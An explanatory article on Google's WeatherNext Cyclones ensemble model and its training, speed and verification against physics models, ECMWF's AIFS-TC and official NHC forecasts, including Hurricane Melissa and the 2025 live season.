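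The adjustments also become smaller in later stages. The training method, AdamW, limits how far a parameter can move in one round to roughly a preset learning rate. This rate peaks at 0.0008 in stage 1 and at 0.00008 in stages 2 to 5. By the end of stage 6 it is a thousandth of the original value, small enough to refine the network without undoing earlier training.

### Practising longer forecasts

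Before stage 6, the network has made only one forecast step at a time, always starting from real analyses. In a 15-day forecast it has to work from its own output, so stage 6 prepares it with rollouts, in which it makes several steps in a row, each building on the last. After 8,000 rounds of single steps, it trains on 4,000 rounds of two-step forecasts, then 1,000 rounds at each length from three to eight steps.

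The score for a rollout is the average over all its steps. When the software works out how to adjust a parameter, it accounts for the effect on the first step and for how a change in that step would alter the second, and so on through the rollout. A flaw that hardly matters after six hours but grows over two days therefore worsens the score more than it did in single-step training. When Alet and colleagues left this stage out, the 2025 model in rare cases gave unstable forecasts, in which the later weather maps consisted mostly of artefacts.

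One referee suggested giving the later steps less weight, since forecasts that far ahead are less certain. The researchers preferred equal weights because they want the model to work at 15 days, far beyond the length of its training forecasts, and they found that emphasizing the later steps helps it do so. Their reply in the *Peer Review File* says the training covers three days, but eight six-hour steps cover two.

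#### Do rollouts weaken storms?

ECMWF has found a drawback of rollout training in its machine-learning model, AIFS, which produces a single forecast instead of an ensemble. *Evaluating training strategies in tropical cyclone forecasts* (Philippé, Van den Bleeken and colleagues, 2026) compares how well three versions of a model close to AIFS forecast the storms of 2022 to 2024. One version was trained only on ERA5, in single steps. The other two were trained further on operational analyses, one in single steps and the other in rollouts of up to 72 hours.

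The version with rollouts had much better tracks than ECMWF's physics model but made storms far too weak. The version with further training in single steps kept most of the improvement in track. Its central pressures were about as good as the physics model's, and better beyond 36 hours. For Cyclone Mocha, which struck Myanmar in May 2023, the four-day forecasts of central pressure were:

| Source | Central pressure |
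|---|---|
| Observed | 944 hPa |
| Further training without rollouts | 946 hPa |
| ECMWF's physics model | 959 hPa |
| Further training with rollouts | 971 hPa |

The cause is the combination of rollouts with the error measure, the mean squared error. Suppose a storm with a central pressure of 950 hPa is equally likely to be at either of two places in three days, and the pressure at the other place will be 1,010 hPa. A model that shows the full storm at one place is right half the time and 60 hPa off at both places the other half, for an average squared error of 1,800. A model that shows 980 hPa at both places is always 30 hPa off, for a squared error of 900. Training therefore favours showing a weak storm at both places over a full-strength storm at one. There is little doubt about where the storm will be six hours ahead, so single-step training has much less of this effect. *An update to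 ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) similarly attributes a lack of extremes in the model's cloud forecasts to the squared error.

WN-C's score, where lower is better, instead favours the full-strength storm in this example. Two members that both show 980 hPa score 30, while two that each show the full storm at a randomly chosen place score 15 on average. In principle, WN-C can therefore be trained on long forecasts without learning to flatten its storms. Its intensity forecasts also come from the storm maps, which can correct for a storm that is too weak on the weather maps. The published comparisons of Google's model with and without rollouts do not test this directly, because they cover general weather and track probabilities but not intensity.

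Leaving out rollouts isn't an obvious solution for ECMWF either, because Philippé and colleagues found that it made forecasts of large-scale weather less accurate, though still better than the physics model's.

### A new version every year

A model can look better than it is if the test storms were in its training data. To avoid this, the WN-C team trains a separate version for each test year, using data only up to the end of the year before. kashif lists three such versions in Google's release:

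| Data up to the end of | Use |
|---|---|
| 2022 | Tests on 2023 |
| 2023 | Tests on 2024 |
| 2024 | Live forecasts in 2025 |

The team fixed the design and training procedure beforehand, so only the data change from one version to the next. For the 2025 weather-only model, Alet and colleagues made their design choices using 2022 weather and kept 2023 for the final test. The separate test year matters because trying many versions and keeping the one that does best on a given year is, in a way, also training on that year.

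The procedure also imitates live use, since a forecaster in 2024 could have had a model trained on data up to 2023 but no later. The ERA5 data in this training set ends in January 2018, so each additional year enters only in stage 6, and the network trains on the most recent storms for at most 18,000 rounds.

Alet and colleagues report that each of the weather-only version's four copies took about three days to train. Each copy used 490 TPU-days of computing, equivalent to about 160 TPUs (Google's specialised processors) running for the full three days. The full WN-C, with storms, takes about four days and 560 TPU-days per copy, or 2,240 TPU-days for all four. Generating a 15-day scenario takes a minute, so the same processor time would produce about 3 million of them. The team told the referees that it would be impractical for them to replicate the training fully independently, so outsiders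 have so far checked the finished model's forecasts instead.

### Do weather and storms have to be learned together?

The WN-C team argues that one network should learn both weather and storms, because a separate storm model would have too few storms to learn from and a single model is easier to maintain. The 2025 weather-only model allows a partial test. Its training differs from WN-C's by leaving out stage 4 and the storm targets in stages 5 and 6.

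Alet and colleagues ran the same conventional tracker on the weather maps of both models for the storms of 2023, with about 1,550 cases at one day ahead and 410 at seven days. WN-C's tracks were better by a small but statistically significant margin at lead times of 5.25 to 7 days. At shorter lead times there was no significant difference. The two models were practically equal at forecasting general weather, so training on storms did not make WN-C worse at it.

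Even the small gain in track forecasts is uncertain. The significance test repeatedly resamples the storms of 2023, which shows whether the result depends on a few unusual storms, but not whether it would hold if the team retrained both models from different random starting values. The authors attribute the slight difference in general weather forecasts to normal variation between training runs, and the difference in track forecasts could have the same cause.

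Joint training hardly changed the intensities estimated from the pressure on the weather maps, so WN-C's large advantage in intensity comes from the storm maps. But this does not show that the network must learn the storm maps together with the weather. A fairer test would add storm outputs to a finished weather model and train only those outputs. WN-C is in this state at the end of stage 4. The team could compare WN-C's storm forecasts from that point with those of the finished model, allowing for the training in between, but has not published such a comparison.

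#### ECMWF's two-step alternative

The best evidence on separate training comes from outside Google. In *AIFS-TC*, Allen, Bruinsma and colleagues (2026) left ECMWF's AIFS model unchanged and trained a second, much smaller system to correct its intensity forecasts. AIFS has about the same grid spacing as WN-C but had no special training on storms. The maximum winds AIFS forecast in 2025 were 29 knots too low on average.

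The correction works on a finished AIFS forecast. A tracker first finds the storm, and the software cuts out the surrounding wind, temperature, humidity and geopotential at four heights. From these, and from the storm's reported state, it calculates 112 summary quantities. A set of decision trees estimates the error of the AIFS forecast from the summary quantities, and a small neural network estimates it from the maps and 33 of the quantities. The corrected wind is

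V = V_AIFS + 0.6 × (trees' correction) + 0.4 × (network's correction)

For example, if AIFS forecasts 55 knots and the two corrections are 40 and 50 knots, the corrected forecast is 99 knots. A separate set of trees and networks corrects the central pressure. The researchers trained the system on storms from 2016 to 2024, gave cases of rapid intensification double weight, and tested it on storms from 2025.

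They compared the results with WN-C's live forecasts, which Google published as FNV3, and with official NHC forecasts where available. The table gives the average error in maximum wind, in knots, over lead times from 12 hours to seven days. WN-C's forecast is the average of its ensemble.

| Storms of 2025 | AIFS | AIFS-TC | WN-C | NHC official |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All basins | 28.9 | 10.8 | 10.2 | – |
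| North Atlantic | 39.7 | 11.7 | 10.6 | 11.9 |
| Eastern Pacific | 31.8 | 10.6 | 10.8 | 9.8 |
| Western Pacific | 22.4 | 9.8 | 9.0 | – |
| North Indian Ocean | 10.9 | 4.7 | 4.6 | – |
| Southern Hemisphere | 25.0 | 10.7 | 11.4 | – |
| Rapid intensification (Atlantic and eastern Pacific) | 71.1 | 20.9 | 23.8 | 20.1 |

Over all basins and for rapid intensification, the differences in error between AIFS-TC and WN-C are not statistically significant. Their overall biases do differ significantly, with AIFS-TC forecasting winds 1.9 knots too low on average and WN-C 4.2 knots too low. In cases of rapid intensification, AIFS-TC, WN-C and the official forecasts were all about 20 knots too low. Some of this bias is inevitable, because the sample contains only storms that did intensify rapidly, and a sensible forecast made beforehand has to allow for the chance that they would not. ECMWF's own account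 of the project, *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* (Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues, 2026), gives AIFS-TC's error in these cases as about 23 knots instead of 20.9, which would put it level with WN-C.

The comparison is probably a little unfair to WN-C. Until 25 September 2025 its live forecasts used the old tracker, which made its intensity forecasts noticeably worse. AIFS-TC also benefited from storm reports revised after the event, although switching to the reports available at the time raised its error by at most 0.3 knots. Unlike WN-C's network, AIFS-TC receives the storm's reported state at the start of the forecast. This may be why it did slightly better at short lead times and WN-C slightly better at long ones, though these differences too are within the margin of error.

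Even with these reservations, AIFS-TC is strong evidence that a model can forecast maximum wind well without joint training. It was trained on only nine years of storms, yet it nearly matched a network trained on storms since 1979. In its argument about scarce data, the WN-C team seems to underestimate how much a storm model can learn from a finished weather forecast, which already reflects what the weather model learned from decades of data. The result also supports the idea that weather maps with a grid of about 28 km contain most of the information needed to estimate a storm's strength.

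An AI coding agent, Claude Fable 5, designed the 112 quantities, trained the models and ran the tests in a few hours, following a small number of instructions from one scientist. Allen and colleagues report that the agent's first solution was too complicated and that a simpler one, which they asked for, did just as well.

AIFS-TC does less than WN-C, however. It takes the track from AIFS unchanged and doesn't predict wind radii. The version in the test also gives a single value, so it could not estimate how likely a storm is to intensify rapidly. ECMWF is working on some of these limitations. Maier-Gerber and colleagues show a prototype, applied to Hurricane Fausto in July 2026, that corrects every member of the AIFS ensemble. They plan to run the system in real time and evaluate it with specialised forecasters. They also suggest adding satellite images and measurements of ocean heat, neither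 of which WN-C uses directly.

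## The 50-scenario and 1,000-scenario runs and why they are fast

WN-C runs every six hours, each time from a new ECMWF analysis. Google produces a regular ensemble with 50 members and a large one with 1,000. Generating a 15-day member takes just under a minute on a TPU v5p, one of Google's specialised processors. Each member needs only one chip, so the time for an ensemble depends mainly on how many chips run at once.

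### Assembling the two ensembles

For the regular ensemble, each of the four trained copies of the network generates 16 members, on 64 chips in total. Alet and colleagues keep 50 of these 64: 12 from each copy, plus one more from each of the first two. For the large ensemble, each copy generates another 240 members, on 256 chips. Together with the original 64, this makes

4 × (16 + 240) = 1,024

members, which the software thins in the same balanced way to 1,000.

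Generating 64 members and keeping 50 takes no longer than generating only 50, because the members run on 64 chips and stopping at 50 would leave 14 idle. ENS also has 50 perturbed members. Dropping the other 14 doesn't distort the forecast probabilities as long as the selection doesn't depend on what the members forecast. Google publishes all 64 members for WeatherNext 2, the sister model.

The times in this table are estimates. They assume exactly one minute per member and no other delays.

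| | Regular ensemble | Extra members for the large one | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members generated | 64 | 960 | 1,024 |
| Chips | 64 | 256 | – |
| Members per chip | 1 | 3 or 4 | – |
| Chip time | 1.1 hours | 16 hours | 17 hours |
| Elapsed time | 1 minute | 4 minutes | 5 minutes |

The *Peer Review File* reports that a real run of 1,000 members takes about 20 minutes on 256 chips, including the time to write the results to disk. That is 85 chip-hours, five times the estimate. Writing the output probably accounts for much of the difference. At four bytes per number, the weather maps take up 21 gigabytes per member, or 21 terabytes for 1,000 members. To save them all, the system would have to write 17 gigabytes per second for the full 20 minutes. The storm forecasts are much smaller, at about a million numbers for one storm across all 1,000 members.

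The team told a referee in one reply that a single forecast takes about two minutes, but gave a time of just under one minute in other replies. Even at two minutes per forecast, computing the large ensemble would take only about ten of the 20 minutes.

Another referee pointed out that most readers have no access to such hardware and asked the authors to name it in the abstract, which they did. A single TPU v5p would take about 50 minutes to produce 50 members and nearly 17 hours to produce 1,000, by which time two newer analyses would be due. WN-C Mini, the small version of the model, is more practical for users with limited hardware. It could produce 50 members in about 20 minutes and 1,000 in six or seven hours on one older TPU v4.

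### Why physics models take so many steps

WN-C covers 15 days in 60 steps. A physics model needs thousands because the grid limits how far ahead it can calculate at once. In the simplest methods, the model updates each grid cell using only the cell itself and its immediate neighbours. This works only if

u Δt / Δx ≤ 1

where u is the speed of the fastest wind or wave, Δt the time step and Δx the grid spacing. (The exact limit varies with the method.) In a strong jet stream, the wind can reach 100 metres per second. On a 9 km grid, air moving at that speed crosses a cell in 90 seconds. With a longer step, the air that arrives in a cell would come from beyond its neighbours, where the calculation doesn't look. The resulting errors grow from one step to the next until the forecast is meaningless.

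A finer grid therefore needs more steps as well as more cells. On HAFS's 1.8 km inner grid, the same wind crosses a cell in 18 seconds. Some waves in the atmosphere travel at around 300 metres per second, which lowers the limit on step length further, so HAFS divides each of its 72-second steps into shorter ones to calculate the motion of the air.

ECMWF's model avoids the strictest form of the limit in two ways. For each grid point, it traces the wind backwards to find where the air was at the start of the step, even if that was several cells away, and takes the values from there. For the fastest waves, it solves for the new values at all points together instead of extrapolating from the old ones. These methods allow steps of several minutes, although a finer grid still requires shorter steps for accuracy.

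A step of 450 seconds is typical for this approach on a 9 km grid. In that time, a wind of 100 metres per second carries air 45 km, or five cells. A 15-day forecast then takes

15 × 86,400 / 450 = 2,880

steps, 48 times as many as WN-C.

WN-C's six-hour steps have a similar requirement, because the network also needs information from upwind. The same jet stream carries air 2,160 km in six hours, or 77 cells of WN-C's grid. The network can use information from that far away because each attention layer reaches at least 3,500 km, and information can pass through 24 layers in a single step. The network also learned the six-hour change directly from examples, so it doesn't compute the states in between.

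### Fewer values and more suitable chips

ENS also calculates far more values at each step. Its 9 km grid has about six times as many columns as WN-C's grid, and it has 137 levels compared with WN-C's 13, so one ENS state contains roughly 64 times as many values for each upper-air variable. Because an ENS member takes 48 times as many steps, it calculates about 3,000 times as many values per upper-air variable as a WN-C member.

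A single step of WN-C takes a lot of arithmetic, so ENS doesn't need 3,000 times as much. The central part of the network has about 170 million parameters and applies them at 40,962 mesh nodes. This takes about 7 trillion multiplications per step, not counting the attention weights, or about 80,000 for every weather value the step produces. WN-C is fast because it skips most of the intermediate states and fine detail, and because its arithmetic suits the chip.

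Most of that arithmetic is multiplying large matrices. A TPU has circuits built for this, which can reuse a parameter for many mesh nodes after it is loaded from memory once. At 60 steps a minute, the central part of the network alone performs about 7 trillion multiplications per second on one chip. A physics model typically does fewer calculations with each number it loads, so its processors spend more time waiting for data. Its formulas for cloud and rain also need different calculations in different cells, which makes the work harder to organise in large uniform blocks.

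The members of any ensemble, including ENS, can run independently. But for each member, a high-resolution physics model usually has to divide the map among many processors, which exchange values along their shared borders at every step. A WN-C member runs on one chip without exchanging data with other chips, so adding chips shortens the run almost in proportion until each member has its own chip.

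A single regional forecast from the older US hurricane model HWRF took 98 minutes on 91 computer nodes, or about 149 node-hours, compared with one chip-minute for a WN-C member. The ratio of these numbers doesn't measure efficiency, because a node and a TPU are very different machines and HWRF calculated much finer detail. A proper comparison would use energy or money, but Alet and colleagues state WN-C's requirements in chips and minutes.

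The WN-C team told a referee that weather centres may not always be able to run regional models such as HAFS for every active storm, let alone as an ensemble.

### Forty passes per step in GenCast

GenCast uses the same 28 km grid as WN-C and also runs on TPUs, but it is slower because it is a diffusion model, which produces each new weather state by gradually removing noise. It is slower even though it takes 12-hour steps and so needs only 30 of them for a 15-day forecast.

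During training, the software takes a real weather state X and adds random noise to it:

Z = X + σε

Here ε is a map of random numbers and σ sets the strength of the noise. The network receives Z, σ and the two previous weather states, and learns to estimate X. To make a forecast, the software starts with pure noise, since the future state is unknown. The network estimates the clean state, the software moves part of the way towards that estimate, and the network makes a new estimate from the slightly less noisy result. GenCast repeats this about 40 times for each forecast step.

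One pass would not be enough. Suppose a hurricane could be in either of two places in 12 hours. In the first pass, the input is almost all noise, so the network's best estimate is an average of the possible outcomes, with a faint storm in both places. The random pattern in the noise makes one place slightly more likely. As the noise decreases, each estimate gives that place more weight, until the map shows one full-strength storm there. GenCast's members differ because each starts from a different random pattern, which could put the storm in the other place.

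WN-C gets its variety from random numbers inside the network and needs only one pass per step.

| | GenCast | WN-C |
|---|---|---|
| Steps in 15 days | 30 | 60 |
| Passes per step | About 40 | 1 |
| Passes per scenario | About 1,200 | 60 |
| Parameters per network | 57 million | 180 million |
| Time per scenario | About 8 minutes (estimate) | Just under 1 minute |

WN-C needs a twentieth as many passes as GenCast, but Alet and colleagues report that it is only 8 times faster. Each pass through its larger network must therefore take about 20 / 8 = 2.5 times as long as a pass through GenCast's.

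The sizes of the networks roughly account for the observed factor of 2.5. WN-C's layers are 1.5 times as wide as GenCast's, and it has 1.5 times as many of them. The computation in most matrix multiplications grows with the square of the width, so these take 1.5² × 1.5, or about 3.4 times the work. Comparing nodes in the attention layers grows only in proportion to the width, so this takes 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25 times the work. The designers also saved work where data passes between the grid and the mesh. The small networks that process the geometry of each link, for example, are 32 numbers wide in WN-C, compared with 512 in GenCast.

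The *Peer Review File* calls the 8-fold speedup a direct consequence of using one pass instead of about 40. That is the main cause, but the speedup would have been larger if the team had not also used a bigger network and steps half as long.

The team also says that one-pass generation enables 1,000-member ensembles. It does reduce the computation needed, but GenCast could probably produce an ensemble that large too. At eight minutes per member on one chip, 1,024 members would need about 137 chip-hours, or 32 minutes on 256 chips. The advantage may be greater in training. Training on an eight-step forecast takes eight passes with WN-C's design, while a diffusion model that generated each step in full would need about 320, and the software would have to work backwards through all of them to adjust the parameters.

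### Costs outside the forecast run

The estimate of one minute per member does not include training. Training the four copies of the model took 2,240 TPU-days, or about 54,000 chip-hours. If Google ran the large ensemble four times a day, at an estimated 17 chip-hours per run, it would use about 25,000 chip-hours a year. Training therefore took about as much computing as two years of these forecasts. A physics model has no comparable one-time computation, although its development has taken decades of work.

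It also leaves out the analysis. WN-C could replace the 15-day physics forecast for some users, but ECMWF would still have to run its physics model to produce the next analysis. WN-C does save the computation needed to produce the 50 perturbed analyses from which ENS starts its members.

Besides its finer detail, ENS includes quantities that WN-C doesn't predict, such as cloud cover and solar radiation. A solar-power company would need these, while a hurricane forecaster might give them up for a better estimate of the storm's maximum wind. WN-C's speed advantage therefore applies to the outputs it provides, not to everything ENS produces.

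### From the analysis to the forecaster

A fast model still has to wait for its starting data. According to *WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026), ECMWF's analysis includes observations made up to three hours after its nominal time and takes about three more hours to produce and publish. Since a new analysis comes only every six hours, the latest one available is between 6 and 12 hours old.

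The next table follows a run that starts from the 06:00 analysis and supports the official US hurricane forecast at 15:00.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 06:00 | Nominal start of the run |
| 09:00 | Last observations that the analysis can include |
| About 12:00 | ECMWF's analysis becomes available |
| 12:00 | The forecast cycle begins |
| 12:30 | Latest useful arrival time for the run |
| 15:00 | The National Hurricane Center issues its forecast |

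Almost all of the delay comes before WN-C starts, so forecasters would hardly notice if the network took one second instead of one minute. Its speed benefits them mainly by allowing more scenarios, which helps with rare outcomes.

The 12:30 deadline is an exception, because a run that misses it even slightly has to wait for the next cycle, six hours later. Alet and colleagues write that ENS is not available within the required six and a half hours, so forecasters typically use it with a 12-hour delay instead of a six-hour one.

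The timing is tight for Google too. Google aims to deliver WeatherNext 2's weather maps 6 hours 50 minutes after the nominal start, plus or minus about 15 minutes, which would be 12:50 in this example. The much smaller storm-track files can be delivered before the maps are ready, and the WN-C team assumes a six-hour delay for them. The team's margin depends mostly on when the analysis arrives, which Rasp and colleagues put at six hours after the nominal time in one place and five in another.

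Alet and colleagues test ENS with the same six-hour delay as WN-C, although forecasters normally have to wait longer for ENS. If track errors grow by 30 to 40 km a day, an extra six hours would add about 8 to 10 km to the ENS error. WN-C's reported advantage over ENS is therefore smaller than forecasters would see in practice.

#### Shifting an older run to match the storm

The WN-C team first called the shift that forecasters apply to an older run "earlification", because it turns a late forecast into an early one. For a run that is six hours old, a general form of the correction is

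C(τ) = F(τ + 6) + w(τ) × [O − F(6)]

where τ is the new lead time in hours, F the original forecast, O the observed value at the start of the cycle and C the corrected forecast. The weight w determines how much of the correction remains at each lead time. If w is 1 at τ = 0, the corrected forecast begins exactly at the observed value.

At 12:00 on 7 October 2024, Hurricane Milton had winds of 120 knots. Suppose a run from 06:00 had predicted 100 knots for that time and 115 knots for 24 hours later. Its first prediction was 20 knots too low, so the full correction raises the 24-hour forecast to 135 knots. If half the correction has faded by then, the forecast is 125 knots. The same calculation applies to latitude and longitude, so if the run placed the storm 20 km too far west, the full correction shifts the forecast position 20 km east.

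It makes sense for the correction to fade, especially for intensity. A 20-knot error today has little bearing on a storm's strength in five days, when it may be over land or in strong wind shear. Keeping the full correction would then add 20 knots to a storm that has lost its source of energy.

The procedure also shortens each forecast by six hours, because that time has already passed. HAFS's 126-hour forecast becomes five days, and WN-C's 15-day forecast becomes 14 days and 18 hours.

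This correction is the main way a storm's latest reported state affects WN-C's forecasts. It changes the table of storm positions and winds but not the weather maps. If observations put the storm 50 km further north, the software moves its track without recalculating the winds that steer it at its new position. The correction is therefore not data assimilation, as one referee stressed and the authors accepted.

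Another referee could not easily find the word "earlification" in the tropical cyclone literature and asked for a standard term. The authors replied in the *Peer Review File* that warning centres routinely correct late models this way, and changed the name to "interpolation". Rasp and colleagues use "earlification" in their later paper.

### Hourly starts in WeatherNext 3

Since the delay comes mainly from the analysis, a model can reduce it by using fresher data. Google did this with WeatherNext 3, which it announced on 3 September in *Introducing WeatherNext 3, our most advanced and accurate global weather AI model* (2026). The model combines ECMWF's data with images from geostationary satellites, which stay above the same point on the equator and observe clouds, water vapour and temperature. A new global mosaic of these images is ready about an hour after the satellites take them.

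Rasp and colleagues give the example of a run prepared at 14:00. The latest analysis is from 06:00, so the model takes ECMWF's two-hour forecast from that analysis, valid for 08:00. It also takes six hourly satellite mosaics, from 08:00 to 13:00. The run's nominal start time is 08:00, but its newest information is only an hour old. An hour later, the model can start again with everything moved forward by one hour.

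To measure the benefit, the researchers compared running the same model every hour with running it every six hours, assuming each forecast became available seven hours after its nominal start. At 16:00, for example, a user could have the 09:00 run instead of the 06:00 run. For rainfall, the hourly runs gained two to three hours of lead time, close to the average difference in age between the runs. The gain was clearest early in the forecast, as expected, because clouds and rain change quickly.

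The researchers did not measure the same benefit for cyclones. They trained the model to predict storms from hourly starts, using storm records interpolated to every hour, but tested its cyclone forecasts only from the four main daily runs. On 2024 storms, WeatherNext 3 had slightly lower track and intensity errors than WeatherNext 2, and its forecasts of wind extent improved more at one to three days ahead. Its ensemble members generally varied too little in intensity and wind extent. Rasp and colleagues suspect that the larger network overfits the limited storm data.

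WeatherNext 3 has 32 layers with a width of 1,024, so by the same scaling as before, the central part of the network does about 2.4 times as much matrix arithmetic per pass. It also predicts surface weather every hour on a 0.1-degree grid. The developers had to divide the mesh among the available chips to fit the larger network. They trained two copies instead of four and made up for some of the lost variety by randomly switching off parts of the network during forecasts.

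The main runs arrive later than those of WeatherNext 2. Google aims to deliver them 7 hours 45 minutes after the nominal start, and the hourly runs in between after 7 hours 10 minutes. If storm tracks followed the same timetable, a main run would miss the hurricane forecasters' deadline by more than an hour. An hourly run that started earlier could arrive in time, but according to Google's specifications, these runs forecast only 48 hours ahead, compared with 15 days for the main ones. That would cover the 36 hours of a hurricane warning, but not the longer forecasts that emergency services use to prepare.

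## Hurricane Melissa and the tests on storms of 2023 to 2025

Hurricane Melissa was WN-C's most severe test in its first live season. It struck south-western Jamaica at about 17:00 UTC on 28 October 2025, according to CIMSS's *Category 5 Hurricane Melissa makes landfall on Jamaica*, an account by satellite researchers at the University of Wisconsin. Its 160-knot winds tied the record for an Atlantic landfall, and it caused 45 deaths and $8.8 billion in damage in Jamaica, according to preliminary figures from NOAA.

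### The forecast for Jamaica

A week before landfall, the models predicted different paths for Melissa (Michigan Public, 2025). The storm had just formed, and the winds steering it were weak. The table shows the later forecasts and what happened. Category 5, the top of the US hurricane scale, begins at winds of 137 knots.

| Date | Before landfall | Forecast or event |
|---|---|---|
| 23 October | 5 days | WN-C gives about 80% confidence in rapid intensification and a Jamaican landfall |
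| 24 October | 4 days | The NHC forecasts a track over western Jamaica, which proves to be about 20 km off |
| 25 October | 3 days | WN-C's confidence is close to 100% |
| 25–26 October | Almost 3 days | The NHC forecasts a Category 5 landfall in Jamaica |
| 28 October | – | Landfall at 160 knots |

The WN-C percentages come from *Google DeepMind's Hurricane Forecast Model Provides a Whole Extra Day of Warning* (Lapointe, 2026). If they are based on member counts, about 40 of the 50 members showed the outcome five days ahead. Lapointe does not give separate percentages for the landfall and the intensification, or say what wind speeds the members reached.

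The NHC's part in forecasting Melissa is better documented. *2025 NHC Verification Report Preview* (Cangialosi, Martinez and Papin, 2025) says that the NHC forecast Category 5 strength while Melissa was still a Category 1 storm, which it had never done before for any storm. The NHC's intensity forecasts for Melissa were more accurate than those of every model, including WN-C, at nearly every lead time.

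Google DeepMind credits its model with enabling the advance warning. In the Center's account, Cangialosi and colleagues call WN-C "very useful", but they attribute the forecasters' greater confidence to both improved regional hurricane models and AI ensembles. The official intensity forecast was also better than WN-C's, so the forecasters clearly did more than copy the model.

The day before landfall, Melissa's eye was only 10 nautical miles (19 km) wide, according to the National Hurricane Center's *Hurricane Melissa Discussion Number 25* (2025). An eye that size could fit inside one cell of WN-C's grid. In *Newsletter #186*, ECMWF's scientists ask whether the storm was too small for their data assimilation to handle properly, even though aircraft had observed it well. WN-C starts from the analyses that this assimilation produces, so it had to estimate Melissa's strength from data that may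 have misrepresented the storm's core.

One success says little about whether an 80 per cent forecast is right 80 per cent of the time. That takes many storms.

### From member counts to probabilities

To find the chance that a storm will strike a town, the software counts the members in which the storm's centre passes within a set distance. To find the chance of, say, 34-knot winds there, it uses the predicted radii to draw the area of those winds in each member, then counts the members in which that area covers the town.

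The count can refer to one moment or to a whole period. For a period, the software also has to fill in the storm's path between the six-hour steps. A storm moving at 20 knots travels 120 nautical miles in six hours. If its 34-knot winds extend 40 nautical miles from the centre, the areas drawn at two successive steps are 40 nautical miles apart, and a town between them would wrongly appear safe.

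To calculate the probability of rapid intensification, the software counts the ensemble members in which the maximum wind rises by at least 30 knots in 24 hours. If it rises by 45 knots in 15 of 50 members and by 10 knots in the other 35, the probability is 30 per cent. The average rise is 20.5 knots, which is below the threshold, so the ensemble average alone would not show rapid intensification.

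A forecaster who needs a yes-or-no answer has to choose a threshold. Here is a made-up example with ten real cases of rapid intensification:

| Warn if the probability is at least | Cases caught | False alarms | Share of cases caught | Share of warnings that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8 | 8 | 80% | 50% |
| 50% | 4 | 1 | 40% | 80% |

A lower threshold catches more cases but causes more false alarms. Alet and colleagues plotted this trade-off for WN-C at many thresholds, using the first 24 hours of each forecast. One referee could not easily see from the diagram that WN-C did better than the high-resolution physics models. Alet and colleagues replied in the *Peer Review File* that when the models caught the same share of cases, a larger share of WN-C's warnings was often right. Their claim applies to the Atlantic and eastern Pacific, where the regional models run.

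### Track errors compared with ENS

The main tests use storms from 2023 and 2024, each forecast by a version of WN-C trained only on data from before that year. The tests follow the NHC's verification rules. A forecast counts only if the system was a tropical or subtropical cyclone at the time and every model in the comparison predicted a cyclone. An ensemble's forecast is the average of the members that still contain the storm.

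Alet and colleagues report that at the lead time when ENS's average track error reaches 300 km, WN-C's is about 200 km. WN-C takes 27 hours longer to reach a 300 km error. Between 2005–2014 and 2015–2024, the lead time at which ENS reaches that error grew by about 22 hours, which is the basis for Google's statement that WN-C represents a decade of progress.

The 27-hour advantage is convincing evidence that WN-C forecasts tracks better, because both forecasts are ensemble averages and both models forecast the same storms. The comparison with a decade of progress is looser because the two periods for ENS contain different storms. Part of WN-C's accuracy also comes from the same improvements in observations and analyses that helped ENS, as the paper acknowledges.

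#### Storms that a model missed

One referee objected that the test favours cautious models because it includes only storms that every model predicted. If a cautious model predicts only the six most obvious of ten storms, the comparison leaves out the other four, so those misses don't lower its score. The referee asked for each model's hit rate.

The authors cited their tests of strike and wind probabilities, which include every storm in the archive and penalise both misses and false alarms. They also argued that a hit rate would be unfair to regional models such as HAFS, which may not run for every storm.

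The probability tests address the main worry, since a model that missed many storms would score badly on them. But they combine misses with errors in position and size, so they don't show how often WN-C fails to predict a storm. The argument about HAFS doesn't apply to ENS, which covers the whole globe as WN-C does, so reporting hit rates for WN-C and ENS would have been fair and informative.

### Intensity errors compared with HWRF and HAFS

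Alet and colleagues measure progress in intensity forecasting against HWRF, the older US hurricane model, because it has the longest continuous record. At the lead time when HWRF's average error reaches 15 knots, WN-C's error is 4 knots lower, and it reaches 15 knots 40 hours later. Between 2009–2014 and 2019–2024, the lead time at which HWRF's error reached 15 knots increased by about 31 hours.

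HAFS is the more relevant comparison today. WN-C's average intensity error is lower than that of HAFS at almost all lead times, and its wind extent errors are lower at all of them. A map of the results shows that WN-C predicts the track better nearly everywhere, but HAFS has the lower intensity error at many of the places storms passed through. These places do not cluster in one ocean or near land, so a forecaster can't use a storm's location to decide which model's intensity forecast to trust.

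#### An average against a single forecast

HWRF and HAFS each produce one forecast, while WN-C's forecast in these tests is the average of 50. Averaging cancels some of the random error, and a referee called the comparison unfair. The authors concede that ensemble averages have a systematic advantage, but they defend the comparison because forecasters use ensemble averages this way and the NHC's own verification compares them with single forecasts.

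A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. In a reliable ensemble, the real storm behaves like one more member. If σ is the typical distance of a member from the centre of the distribution, a single member's typical error is √2 σ, and the error of a 50-member average is

√(1 + 1/50) σ ≈ 1.01 σ

The single member's error is therefore about 1.4 times as large. WN-C's average error is 11 knots where HWRF's is 15, so one WN-C member would be off by about 15 knots. On this estimate, averaging could explain most or all of WN-C's advantage over HWRF.

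This weakens the case that WN-C represents an individual storm's intensity better than a high-resolution physics model, though the advantage is still useful to forecasters, who want the smallest error however the model achieves it. Scores for single WN-C members would settle the question, but the supplement defends the use of averages without including those scores.

### The live season of 2025

Tests on past storms leave some room for choices that happen to favour the new model, though live forecasts leave much less. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) scored the models that forecasters had in 2025, including WN-C's ensemble average. It adjusted the forecasts of late models to the storm's latest observed position and strength, as forecasters do.

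The table gives the average track error in kilometres, converted from nautical miles. "ECMWF" is the centre's global physics model, and "consensus" is the standard average of several models.

| Basin and lead time | WN-C | NHC official | HAFS-A | ECMWF | Consensus | Forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic, 1 day | 49 | 58 | 84 | 70 | 67 | 170 |
| Atlantic, 3 days | 123 | 151 | 198 | 190 | 183 | 103 |
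| Atlantic, 5 days | 321 | 312 | 334 | 323 | 351 | 59 |
| Eastern Pacific, 1 day | 51 | 51 | 61 | 65 | 50 | 157 |
| Eastern Pacific, 3 days | 84 | 97 | 158 | 131 | 120 | 87 |
| Eastern Pacific, 5 days | 162 | 207 | 302 | 252 | 238 | 49 |

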